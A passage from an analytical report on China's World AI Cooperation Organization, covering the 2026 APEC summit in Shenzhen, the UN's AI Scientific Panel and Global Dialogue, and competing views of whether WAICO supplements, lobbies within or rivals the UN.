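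Many of these governments also have other places to discuss AI. The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence works from principles agreed at the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, and SESEC presents WAICO as the partnership's counterpart for the developing world. The United Kingdom hosted an international AI summit in 2023, followed by South Korea in 2024, France in 2025 and India in 2026. None of the four hosts is on the list of 37. China criticized the summits for neglecting what developing countries wanted, and that complaint probably helped WAICO recruit members.

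The American retreat from international talks also helped. Arindrajit Basu of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told India's World that the United States was withdrawing from the forums that set norms for AI and cyberspace, and from funding cyber diplomacy, while China was keen to show leadership. Basu thinks China hopes to win support in the Global South for a state-centred vision of technology. On his account, some governments signed partly because China had made an offer. That explanation fits Oman's stated reasons better than it fits Russia or Iran, which had plenty of other reasons to join a body without the United States.

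### APEC in Shenzhen, November 2026

A year after Gyeongju, China hosted the APEC leaders in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. WAICO seemed a likely topic, as China had ratified the agreement less than two weeks earlier. On 16 November, Xiong's *Riding the wave of innovation* (2026), a Xinhua feature on Xi's plans for the region, called the organization "a public good for improving global AI governance". The next day Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired APEC's senior officials, said that members had reached an important consensus on AI, describing it as a shared focus on safe deployment and responsible use, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026).

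Xi did not mention WAICO in either of his main speeches. On 18 November he told business leaders that the region should deepen cooperation on AI. The next day, in *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (Xi, 2026), he told the other leaders that AI and the digital economy were engines of growth and asked them to encourage AI's broad application. The complete Chinese text does not mention the organization either. But Xi did ask for an "open, fair, just and nondiscriminatory environment" for cooperation in science and technology, and the founding agreement uses almost the same words to describe the environment WAICO should create for AI.

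Xiong (2026) reported in *Xi chairs APEC meeting, calls for building Asia-Pacific community* that Xi promised APEC $20 million for its practical work, a new research centre in Shenzhen, and new bodies for cooperation on digital technology, cross-border data, clean energy and small businesses. None of these requires anyone to sign a treaty.

The leaders' main text, the Shenzhen Outlook, doesn't mention WAICO either. The Chinese version uses the term "artificial intelligence" only three times: in a warning about deliberate misuse, in the name of the AI Initiative from Gyeongju and in the title of a ministers' meeting. Elsewhere the leaders wrote of "digital and emerging technologies", a phrase also used in the title of a separate statement they adopted that day, the *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity* (People's Daily, 2026).

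APEC's consensus rule is enough to explain the omission, as it was in Gyeongju. Xi could have mentioned WAICO himself without anyone's agreement, but he did not. As host, he wanted an agreed declaration, and at least 13 of the governments present could have joined WAICO but had not. He may have judged that raising it would start an argument without gaining any signatories.

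## How the organization relates to the United Nations' work on AI

China has been keen to connect WAICO with the UN, although Xi left the organization out of his main speeches in Shenzhen. WAICO has developed alongside the UN's own work on AI. Li Qiang proposed it a month before the UN General Assembly agreed on the design of its own two AI bodies, and the signing in Shanghai came nine days after the first UN meeting of its kind ended in Geneva.

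### What the UN has set up

On 22 September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement on international cooperation. In one of its annexes, the Global Digital Compact, governments made shared commitments on digital technology and decided to create a scientific panel on AI and start a global dialogue on AI governance. They settled the details without a vote on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel and the dialogue deal only with non-military AI, as WAICO does.

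The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years and do not represent their governments. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The Panel reviews existing research and publishes one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It can warn governments that a type of AI system is dangerous, but telling them to ban it would exceed its mandate. The resolution that created the Panel gives it no power to demand test results from a company.

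The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to every UN member, along with companies, researchers and civil society groups. It meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York, and its two co-chairs write a non-binding summary. The UN Secretariat has to support the Dialogue and the UN's scientific panel on AI from existing resources. Governments and private donors can contribute more, but the resolution requires the contributions to be public. WAICO would have a similar disclosure rule only if its Council adopted one.

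The United States objected when the Assembly took up the Panel's appointment in February 2026. Its representative called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and asked for a recorded vote, according to the UN's account of the meeting. The Assembly appointed the 40 experts by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. China asked the Panel to treat capacity building as a core issue.

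The Panel's preliminary findings were ready by June. The experts warned that AI could do "catastrophic harm", whether by itself or because people misuse it, according to *From AI to ‘killer robots’* by UNRIC, a UN information centre. They also found that AI was outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt.

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of "emerging convergence" reported by the co-chairs, who were from El Salvador and Estonia. The first is that AI has great promise for development if countries gain the capacity to use it and not just access to it. The second is that gaps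 in computing power, data and skills persist and will take investment to close. The third is that human rights, above all the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life. The fourth is that no single government or company can govern AI alone, and that the UN is well placed to bring governments and companies together.

Almost any government could accept all four areas of convergence. They set no common safety test, no threshold for dangerous systems and no deadline. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, argue that the UN lacks the legal authority to turn such discussions into commitments it can enforce. They also point to the absence of the United States, whose policies influence many smaller countries.

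The second Dialogue may matter more. It will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, co-chaired by ambassadors from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Neither country has signed the WAICO agreement. Under resolution 79/325, the co-chairs will consult governments to agree "common understandings" on priorities for governing AI. The results will feed into a review of the Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when members may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue.

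### WAICO's legal position

WAICO is outside the UN system. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the founding agreement describes it as an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, but the General Assembly has no say over its budget, its staff or its Council's decisions. The UN's specialized agencies, such as the International Telecommunication Union, are also separate organizations, but they have formal agreements with the UN on how they work together. Neither WAICO's founders nor the UN has announced such an agreement for WAICO.

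The main legal link is a clause in Article 3 that, according to Magliveras, makes it one of WAICO's functions to promote global AI governance and "convergence with the process within the U.N. framework". Convergence could mean that WAICO adjusts its guidelines to fit what governments agree in the Dialogue, or that its members try to get the UN to adopt what they have already agreed in Shanghai. Since WAICO only has to promote convergence, it could keep a standard that most UN members disliked.

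The question matters because the two agendas overlap so much. The table compares WAICO's purposes and functions with the topics that resolution 79/325 assigns to the Dialogue.

| Subject | Global Dialogue | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and trustworthy AI | Topic for discussion | A purpose, but no specific function |
| Capacity building | Topic for discussion | A function |
| Compatible national rules | Topic for discussion | A function, along with technical standards |
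| Open-source AI | Topic for discussion | A function |
| Human rights | Topic for discussion | Not listed |
| Matching suppliers with users | Not listed | A function |

WAICO can run projects on subjects that the Dialogue can only discuss. None of its listed purposes or functions concerns human rights. China could answer that WAICO has pledged to follow the UN Charter, whose purposes include promoting human rights. Still, a government that wanted to raise AI surveillance could cite an agenda item in the Dialogue, while in WAICO it would have to rely on that general pledge.

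The two also differ in who can attend. More than 1,000 organizations from industry, civil society and research took part in the Geneva meeting. According to SESEC, WAICO's Council may grant observer status to non-member states and intergovernmental organizations. SESEC mentions no equivalent for companies or civil society groups.

### What Guterres endorsed

Guterres spoke at WAIC the day after he attended the signing. He named WAICO once in the speech, which the UN's *Secretary-General* (2026) prints in full. He praised Xi's 2023 Initiative as a strong message of Chinese commitment and leadership, and called WAICO "its natural development". The phrase is friendly but mostly describes the organization's origin. He did not urge any government to join WAICO, nor did he offer it a partnership with the UN.

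Guterres said that every nation needed a seat at the table in governing AI, and that "the table has now been built through the Global Dialogue on AI Governance", the UN's own forum. Xinhua's report left out the sentence on the Dialogue and put the remark about a seat shortly after the one about WAICO, so its readers could easily have concluded that Guterres meant a seat in WAICO.

He did ask for full support for two UN projects that would do some of the same work. One is a network of national centres for AI capacity building. More than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for it. The other is a planned Global Fund for AI. In Geneva he had said that the fund would build skills, data and affordable computing power, according to the UN's *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*.

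The warmest endorsement appears in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Meets with U.N. Secretary-General António Guterres* (2026), which reports that Guterres spoke highly of the initiative and said the UN would support WAICO "in playing an important role". The UN's note on his meeting with Xi the same day, *CHINA / GUTERRES XI JINPING* (2026), mentions AI but not WAICO. The note doesn't contradict the Chinese account, since the meetings were separate. Guterres may well have said something like what China reports, but he chose more limited words in public.

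Even a stronger public statement would have committed the UN to little. A Secretary-General can direct UN staff to cooperate with WAICO, but only the member states can change the mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and his successor may take a different position on WAICO.

### A supplier of training and technology

Chinese officials present WAICO as a way to support the UN. Wang told Guterres that it had three purposes: to promote AI that benefits people, to help the Global South keep up, and to support the UN "in playing its primary role" in AI. SESEC likewise lists implementing the Global Digital Compact as one of WAICO's priorities.

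Chinese scholars describe a similar division of labour. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao et al., 2026), a Fudan University report, treats the UN as the principal channel for governance and WAICO as a platform for cooperation with the Global South. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), a podcast from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), presents WAICO as a way to give Global South countries more of a voice. Yao Xu led the Fudan report and was also a guest on the podcast, so the two sources are not fully independent.

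The best evidence for this view is that the UN bodies can do little in practice. A two-day meeting is too short to train a health ministry's staff, the Panel's job is to assess research, and the Global Fund was still only a proposal in July. An organization that delivered courses, software and technical help would therefore add something, whatever China's motives for creating it.

The claim about giving countries a voice is weaker, because 163 countries sent delegations to Geneva. Aneja and Gupta report that more than half of the written suggestions for the Dialogue came from Asia and Africa. Developing countries can already speak at the UN, but many of them lack computing power and money.

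China could also have put more of its effort into the UN's network and fund. In 2025 the BRICS countries, including China, adopted a declaration that rejected fragmentation and duplication in AI governance, as Yao and colleagues themselves note. The Chinese account is least convincing on WAICO's function of aligning national rules and technical standards, which goes well beyond supplying training.

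Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies, takes a similar but less flattering view. In the institute's collection of expert comments, *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), she describes WAICO as mostly a container for work that China already does with individual countries. That fits Xi's promises of July 2026, which gave WAICO no role. If she is right, WAICO poses little threat to the UN, but WAICO's members may gain little that they could not have got from China directly.

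### A caucus for UN negotiations

Two months before the signing, Basu (2026) predicted in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, that WAICO would have a more political role, with China using it to build a preliminary consensus on AI governance and then coordinate positions at the UN. Blablová also thinks WAICO may give China a "standing constituency" there.

The agreement that followed is consistent with the prediction. Building consensus on policy is one of WAICO's functions, and the Council will bring its members together every year. China has also organized support at the UN before. In 2024 the Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI capacity building. China and Zambia, which has signed the WAICO agreement, now chair a group of friends on the subject. Basu says the group is made up of 80 countries and UN entities.

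But a caucus of the 38 signatories, about a fifth of the UN's 193 members, could not control the General Assembly. If every member voted, an ordinary resolution would need 97 votes, so the signatories would need 59 more. They could not block one by themselves either. They would have more influence in a negotiation that aims at consensus, such as the consultations planned for 2027, because 38 countries holding out together would be hard to ignore.

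Countries also routinely coordinate their positions before UN meetings. When the Assembly appointed the Panel, Cyprus spoke for the 27 EU members and 15 other states, together a larger group than WAICO's signatories. Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a much larger bloc of developing countries. China therefore did not need WAICO to find allies. WAICO could add a permanent staff in Shanghai and a narrower membership that has already accepted a Chinese initiative.

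Basu himself doubts that those members would follow China, since developing countries have used Chinese AI products and attended Chinese seminars without endorsing China's state-centred view of technology. He expects many to keep dealing with the EU and the United States as well. Georgia, for example, was one of the 15 states that joined the EU's statement on the Panel in February, and it signed the WAICO agreement in July.

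### A rival source of standards

The most critical accounts concern the standards that countries adopt. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, wrote about China's AI diplomacy in general, before the WAICO agreement existed. They argue that if other countries adopt Chinese regulatory standards, Chinese companies will find it easier to export their models and American companies will face higher costs. They also worry about what the standards contain. For example, a safety benchmark from a Chinese government think tank tests how models handle "sensitive politics", including territorial sovereignty and historical issues. A ministry that used it as a general safety test would also be adopting a test of political censorship.

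Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, another contributor to the CEIAS collection, raises a similar concern about WAICO, which he sees as one of several parallel institutions led by China. He thinks it can matter without replacing existing forums, because it can train officials and make Chinese approaches seem normal, and its members can then promote those approaches elsewhere. He adds that China prefers the parts of the UN system in which governments decide to those that give civil society an equal place.

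WAICO's design gives this argument some support. Its listed functions omit human rights, only states can be members, and its work on technical standards overlaps with existing bodies' work. But there is little sign so far that it has weakened the UN. China took part in the UN process, and no WAICO signatory opposed the Panel or abstained in the February vote. The United States' absence from Geneva probably reduced the Dialogue's influence more than the treaty signed nine days later did.

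Blablová expects Chinese norms to spread more through infrastructure and software than through official documents, and this could happen without WAICO. Studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring their safeguards, than comparable Western ones. She sees a possible benefit if WAICO's members demand better safety testing, since this would make people who use those models anywhere safer.

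Magliveras puts much of the blame for the competition on the UN. He argues that it has done little of substance on AI regulation and that its current initiatives cannot produce binding law, which makes outside projects such as WAICO more important. He suggests that WAICO could join the Dialogue's deliberations as an organization, and that if the Panel were asked to draft a legal instrument, WAICO's work could be central to the draft. The Panel would need a new mandate for that, because its reports cannot be prescriptive.

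The UN's failure to regulate AI leaves a gap, but WAICO has no clear power to make binding rules either. The problem extends beyond the UN. Magliveras found that nobody had ratified the Council of Europe's binding AI convention by August 2026. WAICO is better placed to meet the demand for training and technology.

Among the critics, Wong and Fedasiuk urge the United States to take part in multilateral work on AI so that China does not shape it alone. A 2025 editorial in *Nature* urged governments to engage with China's efforts. A government that distrusts WAICO could do so with little commitment by becoming an observer. It could read the draft standards and object early, but it would have no vote, and its presence would give the organization some of the legitimacy that Caster fears.

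### Evidence that could separate the three views

If WAICO mainly supplements the UN, its projects should start to appear alongside the UN's. It might pay for courses through the capacity-building network, contribute to the Global Fund or share its training materials with UN agencies. China's nomination of a centre to the network slightly supports this view, but it came from China, not WAICO.

A caucus would show up in joint statements and votes. A speech at the UN on behalf of WAICO's members would be fairly clear evidence. Similar votes would be harder to interpret, because many of the signatories agreed with China long before they joined. A researcher would need to compare how each country's votes changed after it joined with how the votes of similar countries that stayed out changed. The February vote on the Panel is a poor starting point, because almost every country that took part voted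 the same way.

Shared wording can also be misleading evidence of Chinese influence on UN texts. Chinese officials often call AI an international public good, but Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian co-chair of the first Dialogue, also called for AI to become a "global public good", as quoted by the ITU, and Estonia has not signed the WAICO agreement. More specific text would be better evidence, such as a testing method or definition that WAICO's Council adopted first and its members then proposed at the UN.

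The view that WAICO is a rival would gain support if its members adopted technical standards that conflicted with those of existing bodies, or began sending junior officials to the Dialogue and ministers to Shanghai. It would be even stronger evidence if the signatories pushed to end or shrink the Dialogue in the 2027 review.

None of this evidence seems to exist yet. In November 2026 China was still preparing WAICO to start work, so the Council had made no decisions that members could take to New York or that could be compared with a UN text. The consultations around the May 2027 Dialogue could be the first test, provided two more signatories ratify in time for the Council to meet beforehand.
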